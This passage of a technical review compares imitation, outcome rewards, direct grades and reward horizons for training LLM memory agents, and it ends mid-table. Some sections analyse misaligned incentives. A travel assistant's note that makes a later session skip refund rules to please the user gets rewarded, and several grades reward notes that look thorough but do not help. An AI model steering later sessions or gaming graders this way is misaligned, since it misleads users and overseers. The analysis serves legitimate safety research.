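The choice of teacher is probably part of the explanation. The imitation-trained agent in Memory-R1 copied GPT-5, while the one in MEM1 copied the older GPT-4o, which was poor at using MEM1's kind of memory. Copying it couldn't be expected to produce a good memory agent. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o in a simulated online shop, where it earned an average reward of 25.5 with its full history but only 13.8 with MEM1's prompt and rewritten memory. MEM1, trained on outcomes in the same shop, earned 70.9.

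*MemSearcher* (Yuan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar agent whose results support this explanation. The agent rewrites a memory of up to 1,024 tokens after every search. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 14.4% on seven question sets without training, 28.5% after imitation and 43.8% after training on outcomes, so imitation recovered about 48% of the gain. The model it imitated had 72 billion parameters but no special training for this kind of memory. An untrained model with 14 billion parameters scored 27.7%, roughly the same as the small model after imitation, so size alone didn't make a model good at the task.

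Besides managing memory, MEM1 has to learn what to search for and when to stop, whereas in Memory-R1 a fixed program retrieves the notes. Search-R1, which learned to search from outcomes but kept its whole history, answered 44.5% of single questions correctly, compared with 40.5% for MEM1. Better searching could therefore account for most of MEM1's gain on single questions. Memory matters more when a task has several questions. On tasks with eight, Search-R1 averaged only 0.064 correct answers, although it had trained only on single questions.

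MEM1 also had to learn a lot about searching during training. Around step 150, the agent began to search less while its reward still rose, apparently because fewer searches gave it fewer chances to break the required format. After step 200, it searched more again, and its reward rose faster.

The length of the tasks probably hurt imitation too. Memory-R1's manager makes one short decision about a new fact and a few existing notes. MEM1 writes each passage based on its previous one, so an early mistake can put it in a situation that never arose in GPT-4o's examples. In outcome training, the agent practices recovering from its own mistakes, whereas in imitation it only sees what GPT-4o did.

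### How the test changes the share

Even with the same trained models, the share that imitation recovers depends heavily on how researchers use them. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer questions about whole books. The agent uses search tools to read and takes notes, which remain when its context fills up and the system clears older text. It first learned from about 6,000 attempts by a stronger model, which had added notes to them afterwards, and was then trained with reinforcement learning.

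| How the agent could work | Untrained | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One context window only | 29.6% | 34.4% | 58.6% | 17% |
| Notes carried into new windows | 32.6% | 46.6% | 66.9% | 41% |
| Notes, plus retries after uncertain answers | 36.9% | 59.1% | 67.8% | 72% |

Retries helped the imitation agent most because it made more mistakes that a second attempt could fix. With retries, it used about 73,000 tokens per question, compared with 23,000 for the fully trained agent. A developer could thus recover part of the performance lost by training on imitation if the agent used more tokens on each task.

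The second stage rewarded the agent for correct answers, for stating its confidence accurately, and for following rules about its notes. For example, it had to write a note in every window before the last, and no two notes could be too similar. The gap between the last two stages therefore measures the combined effect of these rewards, not just the effect of rewarding correct answers.

Without the imitation stage, the same kind of training almost eliminated note-taking. The agent stopped carrying notes into new windows within the first 20 training steps and never resumed, because outcome reward can't reinforce useful notes that an agent almost never writes. It still reached 57.5% when allowed to use notes, because it had learned to search and answer well within one window. The corresponding agent trained with imitation first reached 66.3%. Most of the gain over the untrained model therefore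 had little to do with memory, and the part that came from memory depended on imitation.

### Small gaps when other abilities are already strong

Imitation also came close to outcome training in a coding task. In *SWE-MeM*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) taught agents to replace parts of their working history with summaries while fixing software bugs. After imitation, a 4-billion-parameter agent solved 41.6% of the test problems and a 30-billion-parameter one solved 58.8%. Adding reinforcement learning raised these figures to 43.4% and 60.2%.

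The larger model solved 38.6% of the problems without training or the summary tool. Using that figure as the baseline for imitation's share of the improvement would credit imitation with the effect of the tool itself. In another test, an untrained copy solved 58.4% when a proprietary model decided what to summarize and wrote the summaries. Good summaries from another model therefore explain nearly all of the improvement, and imitation taught the agent that skill. But the imitation examples came only from attempts that passed the software tests, so they were already selected by outcome.

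Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, come closer to isolating memory because they trained a separate memory agent and left the agent that did the work unchanged. The memory agent watches the other agent work at a command line, saves facts and failed attempts, and decides when to send a reminder. Wu and colleagues used imitation mainly to teach it the format and basic habits, such as writing compactly and avoiding needless reminders. They used reinforcement learning to teach it when a reminder would help. Together, the two stages raised its reward on validation tasks, and part of the improvement carried over to a separate benchmark. The improvement reflects both what the memory agent saved and when it sent reminders.

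*Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) trained only the part of the system that requests stored notes. Imitation recovered about 40% of a 4.8-percentage-point gain. This part reads memory rather than writing it, so a developer could still train it on outcomes without rewarding writes for their later payoff.

### Imitation and approval

None of these experiments tested approval, and imitation may be a poor guide to how well approval would work. An agent trained on approval learns which of its own notes the overseer prefers, while an agent trained by imitation gets no feedback on its own attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that their imitation agent took notes too often and accumulated errors from one window to the next. An overseer might have noticed and corrected both problems without seeing a final answer. If so, approval would lose less performance than imitation did, though it could lose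 more if the overseer misjudged notes.

The imitation agents' training also depended partly on outcomes. Yuan and colleagues kept only examples that led to correct answers, and Zhang and colleagues kept mostly those. GPT-5 and GPT-4o may have learned some of their habits from outcome reward. To exclude outcomes completely, a developer would need another source of good notes, such as people who write them without knowing what happens later.

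### Rewards that arrive within minutes

The agents trained on outcomes didn't receive the kind of reward that a developer would withhold, either. Memory-R1 tests its manager with a question about a turn of dialogue immediately after the manager changes the notes. If a later edit deletes the fact, the earlier operation still keeps its full reward. Memory-R2, from the same group, addresses this weakness. The gap between imitation and GRPO therefore shows the value of testing a note immediately, and the value of waiting to test it in real later sessions could be larger or smaller.

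In MEM1, MemSearcher and the book-reading agent, the memory lasts for one task. The agent knows the question before it writes anything, so it can keep what helps with it and discard the rest. A travel assistant, by contrast, has to decide what to save before the user asks for the next trip.

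## Memory agents whose writes are graded directly

A developer can grade a note directly instead of waiting to see its effect. Several recent systems do this, and they are the closest existing systems to training on approval. In the most direct comparison, agents trained only on such grades answered questions almost as well as agents trained on final answers, but agents trained on final answers with more careful credit assignment did much better than both. Most of the graders also had information about later questions that a real overseer would lack.

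### How DeltaMem grades notes

In *DeltaMem*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that reads one session at a time, searches its existing notes if necessary, and then adds or updates notes. To create reference notes for judging the agent's notes, they used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to generate 300 users and 25 events in each user's life. For each event, the model first generated the notes an agent should make, then a conversation containing those facts. This produced 7,500 conversations with reference notes.

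A comparison with the reference notes makes up 80% of the reward. Another 10% is for following the required format, and the last 10% is for finding the right existing notes. The comparison pairs each of the agent's new notes with a similar reference note, drops weak pairs, and gives each remaining pair a score equal to the share of the reference note's keywords that the agent included. Then:

precision = sum of pair scores / number of notes the agent wrote

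recall = sum of pair scores / number of reference notes

comparison = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are four reference notes and the agent writes six. Three of these match reference notes and contain all, two thirds and one third of the keywords, so their scores sum to 2. Precision is 0.33, recall is 0.50 and the comparison score is 0.40. With full marks for format and search, the reward is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.52. Leaving out the three unmatched notes would raise it to about 0.66, so the agent has a reason not to store everything.

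This reward covers a single session and involves no later questions, so it excludes the later payoff more completely than the reward in any other system in this section. It still reflects some foresight, because gpt-oss-120b planned each user's events in advance and chose an early fact that later events would revise. An overseer of real conversations would have neither such a plan nor reference notes.

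Training with the grade improved the agent's memory on three benchmarks. PersonaMem consists of multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences change, and HaluMem separately tests how well a system extracts facts, updates them and answers questions.

| Test, with an 8-billion-parameter model | Untrained | Trained on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, F1 | 47.3 | 50.7 |
| LoCoMo, judge | 71.0 | 75.1 |
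| PersonaMem | 57.1 | 63.6 |
| HaluMem, answers | 62.5 | 66.4 |

A 4-billion-parameter model improved by similar amounts. None of the training conversations came from these benchmarks, although Zhang and colleagues built the user profiles with HaluMem's method.

The DeltaMem paper also lists Memory-R1, which learned from outcomes, with an F1 of 33.6 and a judge score of 62.3 on LoCoMo. The trained DeltaMem agent beats that judge score by 12.8 points, but the untrained one already beats it by 8.7, so most of the lead doesn't come from the reward. The training data also differed greatly. Memory-R1 learned from 152 questions about LoCoMo's own conversations, which should help it on this test, while DeltaMem learned from about 6,750 invented conversations and used a newer model.

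The Memory-R1 figures are also doubtful. Five scores in the Memory-R1 row are identical to those of another system, LightMem, and the row's overall F1 is almost 10 points below the one Yan and colleagues published for a model of the same size. DeltaMem therefore shows that a direct grade can improve memory, but not how the same agent would have performed with an outcome reward.

### Grades and final answers in one system

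Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System*. In their system, a builder agent turns conversations into stored facts, a summarizer condenses the facts, and a responder retrieves what it needs and answers a question. In one version, all three agents received the same reward for a correct final answer. In another, the builder was graded on evidence coverage, the summarizer on memory quality and the responder on retrieval precision.

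The researchers tested the system on PersonaMem with histories of three lengths. Averaged over those lengths, it answered this share of questions correctly:

| Training | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Separate grades only | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Final answer only, same reward for every agent | 61.3% | 64.3% |
| Final answer and separate grades | 63.3% | 64.3% |
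| Final answer only, with credit worked out for each agent | 71.7% | 70.0% |

Training with separate grades produced about 91% of the improvement that came from sharing one final reward. Replacing outcomes with grades lowered performance by 1.5 percentage points on average, a difference small enough to be partly chance. But performance with grades was 9.5 points below the result in the last row. The loss from withholding outcomes therefore depends on how well the developer could otherwise have used them.

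Both figures may understate the loss, because the grades probably used information about the later question. Measuring evidence coverage normally requires someone to mark which passages support the answer, and Mao and colleagues give the cost of such labels as a reason to avoid these grades. The figures may also overstate the loss, because the responder lost its reward for correct answers too. A developer who withholds the later payoff only from memory writes could still train the responder on its own results.

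### Dense rewards that depend on the final answer

The method in the last row gives each agent its own score but computes it entirely from final answers. Like the methods that score a reasoning step by finishing the task many times, it samples several continuations of each output. The builder's score for one version of the stored facts is the average reward of all the answers that follow from it, adjusted for length.

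This method would still reward the travel assistant's notes for steering a later session. Suppose the assistant writes "finds fare conditions tedious, keep it short". The developer runs the March session four times with this note and four times without it. Three of the runs with the note earn five stars, compared with two of the runs without it, so the note scores 0.75 against 0.50 and training reinforces it. The score looks like a direct grade because it is specific to this note, but it reflects a later copy of the assistant skipping the refund rules and pleasing the user.

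*MemPO* describes a calculation that takes less compute and needs no extra runs. After each memory step, the training procedure calculates the probability the model assigns to the correct final answer given its new memory, then subtracts the probability the model assigns given the earlier steps. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the memory step gets a reward of 0.2. The procedure adds this to the ordinary reward for a correct answer.

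The memory is still rewarded for its later payoff, because the calculation depends on the answer to a question that the agent has not yet finished. The note about fare conditions would earn credit in the same way if the target were a five-star rating instead of a factual answer.

Such methods improve performance. On tasks that combined two to ten questions, MemPO's agent averaged an F1 of 37.6, compared with 26.3 for MEM1. It also beat an otherwise identical agent that was rewarded only for final answers. Over the first ten steps of ten-question tasks, the probability of the correct answer given the agent's memory rose for MemPO's agent and fell for the agent without the extra reward.

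Mem-T, another memory agent, also turns final results into more frequent rewards. It reached an F1 of 58.7 on LoCoMo in tests by Wang and colleagues. A developer who doesn't reward memory's later payoff can't use these methods or the plain reward for a correct answer.

### Adding a grade to an outcome reward

Other systems keep the outcome reward and use a direct grade to supplement it. In Mem-α, the agent reads a long series of conversations and stores facts in several kinds of memory. Its reward has four parts:

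reward = correct answers + valid format + β × compression + γ × valid content

In *Mem-α*, the language model Qwen3-32B checks whether each write is valid for the kind of memory it changes. A dated event, for example, belongs in a different part of the store from a general fact. This check has a weight γ of only 0.1, yet the paper reports a catastrophic loss of performance without it.

The content check may matter so much, despite being a small part of the reward, because every write in an attempt receives the same score for correct answers and compression. Only the format and content checks distinguish one write from another. But the agent with the content check was still learning from correct answers, so the ablation shows that grading writes can improve outcome training, not that it can replace it.

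*Personalized Memory Rubrics* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines grades and outcomes in another way. The final answer determines whether training makes an attempt's writes more or less likely, and a rubric adjusts by how much. The rubric checks for completeness, timeliness, consistency, conciseness and relevance. Some checks apply to every user and others to a single user. For one user whose tastes changed often, the rubric treated any preference older than two conversations as out of date.

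A frozen copy of the agent reads the rubric and calculates how probable it finds each word that the agent wrote. If it finds a word more probable than the agent did, and the attempt led to a correct answer, the word gets extra credit:

credit = attempt's credit × (1 + 0.5 × novelty × (weight − 1))

Novelty is near 1 for new wording and near 0 for text carried over from the old memory. The weight can't exceed 1.28, so the rubric can raise a word's credit by at most 14%.

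A language model writes the rubric by comparing attempts that led to correct answers on later questions with attempts that led to wrong ones, and revises it as training continues. Han and colleagues also check that the rubric's scores correlate with success. If they don't, that round of training uses only final answers. The frozen copy can grade a note without seeing the question, but its criteria come from past results, and the final answer still decides the direction of training.

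On PersonaMem's shorter histories, the agent answered 76.8% of questions correctly with the rubric's weighting and 62.2% without it. On longer histories, the figures were 69.5% and 52.8%. MemCoE, which rewards updates according to a language model's judgement and one hand-written guide for all users, scored 67.5% and 58.7%. (The comparison with MemCoE may involve different questions. Its score on the shorter histories corresponds to 112 correct answers out of 166, while the two scores for the rubric system fit a total of 185.)

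Using grades badly led to worse results than using none. When the researchers also applied the rubric to failed attempts, accuracy on the shorter histories fell to 57.2%. It fell to 54.1% when they stopped turning checks that recurred across users into general ones. Very noisy approval was similarly harmful in the camera game. Han and colleagues explain the drop from grading failed attempts by noting that it is easier to identify useful decisions in a successful attempt than the decision that caused a failure. An overseer whose grades replaced outcome rewards entirely would have to judge both good and bad notes.

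### What the grader can see

One test of whether a grade leaves out the later payoff is whether it would change if the user later asked for something else. DeltaMem's grade would stay the same, because its reference notes are fixed before any question exists. Mem-α's content check would also stay the same, but the rest of Mem-α's reward would change.

All-in-One Memory fails this test even though its agent is trained only on grades. Wang and colleagues first taught the grading model to reproduce scores based on how much new supporting evidence each search or note captured. They then trained it to prefer the scores of a reasoning model that had read the whole attempt. A different user question would change which passages count as evidence, so the same note could get a different grade.

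The scores below come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| System | What graded the write | What the grader had | With the grade | Without the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaMem | A formula | Reference notes, but no later questions | 75.1 | 71.0, untrained |
| Builder, summarizer and responder | Separate scores for each agent | Probably the passages supporting the answer | 61.3% | 62.8% with a shared final reward, 47.0% untrained |
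| All-in-One Memory | A trained grading model | The correct answer, its evidence and the whole attempt | 61.0 | 58.7 for Mem-T, a different system |
| Mem-α | Qwen3-32B | The content of the write | 0.642 | Far lower, with outcome reward kept |
| Personalized Memory Rubrics | A frozen copy of the agent | A rubric based on earlier right and wrong answers | 76.8% | 62.2%, with outcome reward kept |

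Of the systems trained only on grades, the two that came closest to the performance of outcome training, or beat it, probably both used information about the later question. DeltaMem didn't use that information, but it has no matched version trained on outcomes. The missing experiment would train the same agent twice with the same grading model, showing the grader the later question in only one run. The difference in performance would measure how much of the grades' benefit comes from knowing the question in advance, which a real overseer wouldn't.

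### Rules written by hand

A developer can also use fixed rules, without any training, to anticipate how long a memory will be useful. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) uses a language model to sort facts into 11 categories, such as identity, preferences and travel arrangements, and then applies fixed rules to decide how long each fact stays relevant. A note about tomorrow's flight expires after the flight, a new rent replaces the old one, and a fact about someone's identity fades slowly. Mullick and Tüzün set the rates by hand and did not fit them to benchmark results.

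The Fortunate Recall paper introduces a benchmark of 516 questions whose answers depend on whether a fact is still current. A language model judged the notes each system retrieved. Fortunate Recall's notes passed on 76.9% of the questions, compared with 66.9% for Memory-R1's.

But this version of Memory-R1 had no reinforcement learning. Mullick and Tüzün ran its procedure with GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model than the one Yan and colleagues had trained, and describe the result as an upper limit on how well Memory-R1 works before such training. The hand-written rules therefore led by 10 points over a model that had not been trained for this task, which is not evidence that rules can match a memory agent trained on outcomes. Training could have changed the result considerably, as it did when Yan and colleagues trained only the note manager on LoCoMo.

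Mullick and Tüzün argue that training could not close the gap because Memory-R1 can add, update and delete notes but cannot mark a fact as expired or withdrawn. This is only partly convincing, because a trained agent could learn to include the date in a note about a flight, and it could delete a plan that the user cancels.

Their rules also helped less on BEAM, a benchmark that other researchers had built. Fortunate Recall answered 131 of 280 questions correctly, compared with 92 for Mem0, the memory system that was also Memory-R1's untrained baseline. With the rules switched off, it answered 135. Part of the loss came from rules that replaced facts that were still correct. Hand-written rules avoid rewarding influence over later sessions, but they can discard information that the agent needs.

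### Notes that look thorough but don't help

Any direct grade could reward notes that seem complete and accurate but are of little use later. Mullick and Tüzün found a clear case when they compared their judge's verdicts on retrieved notes with a model's answers from those notes. The judge passed notes from a system called MemoryOS on 70.5% of questions, but the model answered only 13.2% correctly. MemoryOS's summaries often contained no details specific enough to be wrong.

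The mismatch was worst for plans that users had cancelled. MemoryOS got a passing grade on 57% of these questions but answered 7.5% correctly, while Fortunate Recall got a passing grade on 5% and answered 37.5% correctly. An agent rewarded for passing would have learned the less useful kind of memory. No one trained an agent on this grade, so the result shows only that an agent could learn to exploit the flaw.

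DeltaMem trained an agent on a direct grade. On HaluMem, the agent's score for extracting facts rose by 12.6 points, but its score for answering questions rose by only 3.9. Much of the extra detail apparently made no difference to the answers, though some of it might have helped with questions outside the benchmark. Since the answers did improve, the agent was not merely learning to look thorough. Mao and colleagues were concerned that separate grades invite reward hacking, but the ones they tested also raised accuracy by about 14 points over no training.

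The agent's performance depends on how strictly the grader checks details. Zhang and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a measure of overall similarity, which can give a high score to a note that covers the right topic but omits the facts. The agent trained this way scored about 3 points lower on PersonaMem. They also varied how similar two notes had to be before the grader would pair them. The F1 on LoCoMo was 50.7 with a threshold of 0.75, but 47.9 with a looser threshold of 0.5, barely above the untrained agent's 47.3.

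Even the stricter version could accept a note that contradicts the reference. For example, if the reference is that a user "never travels before 9 a.m.", a note that the user "always travels before 9 a.m." could contain every keyword and be similar enough to match. A human overseer would notice this mistake immediately, but might miss a subtler one among hundreds of notes.

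## Experiments that vary how many sessions the reward covers

A developer who doesn't want to replace results with someone's judgement could keep rewarding results but stop counting them after fewer sessions. Several groups have varied this cutoff. In the best-controlled comparison, removing credit for later attempts at the same question lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The differences were larger in games, but those agents replayed the same board or maze, which is unlike most of what a memory agent does.

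### Two rewards for one session

Yan and colleagues designed Memory-R2, the successor to Memory-R1, to learn from conversations of up to 32 sessions. A 7-billion-parameter model extracts facts from each part of a session, then inserts, updates or deletes notes. A much larger fixed model, GPT-OSS-120B, answers questions from the notes.

Each session has its own reward, based on the LoCoMo questions whose evidence lies in that session:

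reward = average F1 on the session's questions − 0.3 × excess memory

Excess memory is the number of tokens stored beyond a set share of the conversation, divided by the length of the conversation. Yan and colleagues calculate the reward in two ways:

| | Global reward | Local reward |
|---|---|---|
| Memory tested | What remains after the last session | What exists just after the session |
| Questions | Those about the session | The same |
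| Attempts compared | 16 runs through the whole conversation | 4 reruns of the one session |
| Starting memory | Different in each run | The same in each rerun |

Suppose the user says in session one that Ana is their sister, and in session five that Ana is moving to Porto. The model is later asked where the user's sister is moving. In one run it saved the first fact and in another it didn't, but it wrote the same good note in session five of both runs. It can answer the question only in the first run, so the global reward can penalize the second run's note for a mistake made four sessions earlier. The local reward avoids this by rerunning session five several times from the same saved memory.

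The global reward, unlike the local reward, also creates a mild incentive to influence later sessions, because training on it favours notes that later copies of the agent leave alone. If session two stores a hotel preference and session nine deletes it, session two loses the credit. Session nine's own reward falls only if one of its questions also needs the preference.

Both rewards use answers to benchmark questions, so neither is approval.

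### The missing run with the local reward alone

Yan and colleagues trained on two LoCoMo conversations and tested on seven others:

| Training | F1 | Judge | Evidence missing from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global and local rewards | 49.7 | 87.1 | 6.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO, no local reward | 46.6 | 82.8 | 10.2% |
| Both rewards, starting directly on 32 sessions | 24.1 | 46.0 | 46.5% |

Adding the local reward raised F1 by about 3 points. F1 had a standard deviation of 0.6 across three runs of the full system, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The local reward also helped on all four types of question. Part of the gain may come from extra attempts, since the reruns add about two per session to the original 16.

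This comparison removes the short-range reward, not the long-range one. A run with the local reward alone would have most directly measured what a memory agent loses when its reward stops at the end of the session, but Yan and colleagues report no such run. The additional ablations in their Appendix E cover question types, the training schedule, speed and variation between runs.

There is some reason to expect a small loss, because the agent is instructed never to drop a stored fact unless new information contradicts it. If the agent obeys, a note that answers a question right after the session should usually survive to the end, and the two rewards would mostly match. They could still differ because notes may become harder to find as the store fills up. It held 194 notes at the end of the training stage with 8 sessions and 483 at the end of the stage with 32.

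### Why training on many sessions can collapse

Memory-R2 trains on 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. When Yan and colleagues used the same compute to train on 32 sessions from the start, F1 on the validation conversation peaked at 0.47 and then fell to 0.27. The share of needed evidence missing from memory rose from under 10% to over 70%. With the gradual schedule, F1 settled at about 0.50 and the share of missing evidence stayed below 7%.

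Yan and colleagues attribute the collapse to early mistakes that carry over from session to session and corrupt the memory. This practical difficulty adds to the theoretical argument that reward over many sessions is noisier.

The collapse is weaker evidence that a shorter reward would have helped. The direct run, which collapsed, differed from the full system only in its schedule, so it still had the local reward. An agent whose reward stopped after each session would also inherit its own bad notes. Keeping the direct run's best checkpoint would have avoided part of the damage, with a validation score only about 0.03 below that of the gradual schedule.

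### Training on one range only

A short-range reward alone can train a good memory agent. In *MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model reads each session along with related older notes and writes questions about the session. The agent processes the session, and a capable model then answers the questions from the resulting memory. The reward is the share of correct answers, with deductions for storing too much or too little, and does not depend on later sessions.

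The 4-billion-parameter agent first imitated Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 50 conversations and then learned from this reward on 50 others. It scored 84.2% on LoCoMo, higher than Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the same setting, although none of its training conversations came from that benchmark. Some of the agent's skill came from imitation, and Memory-R2's judge score of 87.1 comes from a different answerer and judge, so the two scores don't show which range of reward works better.

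*Learning to Remember* (2026) describes the opposite design, in which every session that writes memory receives the average score on all later questions:

reward = 0.5 × share of valid tool calls + average score on later questions

If the agent answers three of four questions correctly, a session with only valid tool calls gets 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, whether it stored the crucial fact or nothing useful. Over many attempts, the agent can still learn which writes help, but each attempt provides little information about any one write.

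*TRUSTMEM* (2026) combines both ranges by scoring the final memory on how well a fixed model answers questions from it and adding a reward for each update that is valid, specific and trustworthy. The per-update reward resembles a direct grade, but the later payoff still counts towards every update's total reward.

### Reflections that pay off on the next attempt

In other experiments, the agent attempts the same task several times, which makes the later value of a note much easier to measure. Jiang and colleagues developed LaMer, a method that trains a written reflection on the reward of the next attempt. They used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and allowed three attempts per task.

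The agent pushed boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban, uncovered safe squares in MineSweeper, or searched a simulated shop for a product, such as slip-resistant loafers in a certain colour and size for under $70. After a failed attempt, it wrote a reflection and started again from the same position. The table compares LaMer with the strongest agent trained on single attempts:

| Task | Training | Solved on first attempt | Solved within two | Solved within three |
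|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Single attempts | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | Single attempts | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Shop | Single attempts | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Shop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On the first attempt, LaMer did worse by 8 percentage points in MineSweeper and 6 in the shop. This is consistent with the agent giving up some immediate success to learn something useful for the next attempt. By the third attempt, LaMer led by 12 to 19 points across the three tasks.

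The single-attempt agent had no access to its earlier attempts in this comparison, so Jiang and colleagues also tested it with those attempts and its reflections available. Its success within three attempts rose to 47.9% in Sokoban and 60.4% in MineSweeper, but fell to 74.0% in the shop. LaMer still led by 8 to 15 points. That gap includes the effect of practicing with reflections, which only LaMer did during training.

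Counting later attempts more heavily did not always help. Jiang and colleagues got the best results with a discount of about 0.6 in Sokoban and the shop, and about 0.9 in MineSweeper. Mistakes in MineSweeper reveal information about the hidden mines, which may explain why giving later attempts more weight worked better there.

The agent solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when it had only its written reflections, compared with 34.8% when it had only a record of its past attempts. In MineSweeper, it succeeded 80.5% of the time with reflections alone and 74.4% with both reflections and the full record. A short note can therefore be more useful than a complete history, and training on the next attempt can teach an agent to write one.

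Some of LaMer's advantage had little to do with memory, however. With Llama-3.1-8B, most of its lead on Sokoban appeared on the first attempt, before the agent had written any reflection. LaMer solved 17.6% of puzzles on that attempt, compared with 5.9% for the single-attempt agent, and two more attempts added only 2.7 points.

### Changing only the credit rule

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, tested the credit rule more cleanly. Their agent, MR-Search, answers a factual question by searching Wikipedia, then reflects on its answer and tries again. It makes three attempts in the main tests and is never told between attempts whether an answer was right.

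During training, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The researchers subtract the average result that other runs achieved on the same attempt, then add the differences from all later attempts, discounted by γ. Suppose the agent is wrong once and then right twice, while half of the other runs are right on each attempt:

| Attempt | Result minus average | Credit with γ = 1 | Credit with γ = 0 |
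|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong) | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 (right) | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| 3 (right) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The first attempt may have found the document that made the second answer possible. Training with γ at 1 encourages that search, while training with γ at 0 discourages it because the first answer was wrong.

Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without credit for later attempts. Averaged over seven sets of questions, it answered 46.0% correctly with the credit and 43.8% without. Accuracy was lower without the credit on every set, by between 0.9 and 2.8 percentage points. Both versions practised making several attempts and reading earlier ones, so this comparison isolates the effect of the credit, unlike LaMer's main comparison.

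Cross-episode credit accounts for much of MR-Search's lead over Search-R1, the agent that learns from single attempts. The paper gives two averages for Search-R1, 42.1% and 43.5%. Cross-episode credit produced about 55% of the lead if the first average is right, or about 86% if the second is. Practice with repeated attempts probably produced most of the rest.

The choice of algorithm mattered even more, as it sometimes did in Memory-R1. When Xiao and colleagues trained MR-Search with PPO and kept the reward for each attempt, it averaged 42.0%, lower than the version without credit for later attempts.

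In another variant, the researchers gave early attempts no reward for their own answers, so those attempts could earn credit only through later ones. This raised accuracy from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a set of questions that need longer searches and more exploration. On the seven other sets, which have simpler questions, it lowered average accuracy from 46.0% to about 44.2%.

The loss of about 2 points comes from withholding later results without putting anything in their place. As with the look-ups in the retail experiment, an overseer's approval of useful searches might have recovered some of the loss, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test this.

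### Exploring games the agent has never seen

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can learn a general habit of using past attempts. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on two others: a maze in which it saw only its immediate surroundings, and Mastermind, in which it had to work out a hidden sequence from clues about its guesses.

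Their method, ORBIT, lets the agent make three attempts at a task and rewards it for the total number of successes. The agent writes no separate notes and instead keeps the full record of its earlier attempts in view. The researchers compared it with an agent that learned from single attempts at the same training games:

| Success on the third attempt | Untrained | Single attempts | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
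| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

With 256 test cases per game, the 10-point gap in the maze is a little more than two standard errors, and the 38-point gap in Mastermind is far too large to be chance. The agent gets only three guesses per attempt in Mastermind, so it usually needs clues from earlier attempts. Training on single attempts didn't reward the agent for using those clues, and the agent trained this way did slightly worse than the untrained model.

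In the maze, both kinds of training made the agent explore more after a failed first attempt. On the second attempt, the untrained model visited 1.6 new positions, compared with 4.1 for the single-attempt agent and 4.7 for ORBIT. Most of the increase in exploration therefore didn't require reward across attempts.

As in LaMer, the single-attempt agent also lacked practice at reading earlier attempts, so these results don't separate the effect of the credit rule from the effect of practice. Lin and colleagues limited training to three attempts because longer records would not have fitted in the model's context of about 32,000 tokens. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what happens over dozens of sessions, where Memory-R2 became unstable.

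### When the next session brings a different task

In LaMer, MR-Search and ORBIT, the agent attempts the same problem again. If it hits a mine in MineSweeper, the mine will be in the same square next time. A note about that square is certain to be relevant, and it helps on the next attempt. Rewarding the agent across attempts therefore teaches it to explore, even if this makes its first result worse.

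The travel assistant rarely has such an opportunity. Once the user has booked the flight to Lisbon, knowing which websites had no suitable flights doesn't help much with booking a train to Lyon. The closest equivalent to exploring would be asking about something that doesn't matter yet, such as whether the user minds changing trains. The question takes up the user's time today and may help next month. Reward that stops at the session's end would discourage asking it, but an overseer could easily see why it might be worthwhile.

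Work on a long project lies in between. A coding agent that returns to the same software tomorrow will probably fix a different bug, but the commands for running the tests will be the same. Spending ten minutes working out why the tests won't start, and writing down the answer, resembles exploration in a game, so the experiments with repeated attempts are more relevant to this kind of note than to one about a user's tastes.

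The gaps in these experiments are hard to convert into a capability cost for real memory, because repeated attempts make the later payoff unusually easy to learn from, without the noise of many unrelated sessions.

But repeated attempts also make it unusually easy to predict how useful a note will be. Any overseer can see that the position of a mine will matter on the next attempt, so rewarding the overseer's approval might recover most of the lost capability in MineSweeper. It could recover less when the note is about a user whose next request is unknown.

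### Credit along chains of notes

In *MemQ*, Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied notes that an agent carries over to different tasks. They never retrained the model. Instead, each note has a numerical estimate of its value, and the agent prefers notes that are both relevant to the task and high in value.

After a task, the agent writes a new note, and the system records which older notes it had retrieved. These links form chains. Suppose the agent used note A when it wrote note B, and note B when it wrote note C. It now retrieves C, solves a task and writes note D. MemQ first calculates how far C's value was off:

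correction = result of the task + γ × value of D − value of C

It then raises or lowers C's value by a fraction of this correction. Each step further back along the chain multiplies the adjustment by γ × λ, where λ is another number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, B gets 40% of C's adjustment and A gets 16%. If γ is zero, only C changes, and the correction counts only the result of the current task. If λ is zero, again only C changes, but the correction also counts the estimated value of D.

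Liao and colleagues tested these settings on new tasks in programming (LiveCodeBench), calling software functions (BFCL) and data science (DSBench):

| Benchmark | Full MemQ | γ = 0 | λ = 0 |
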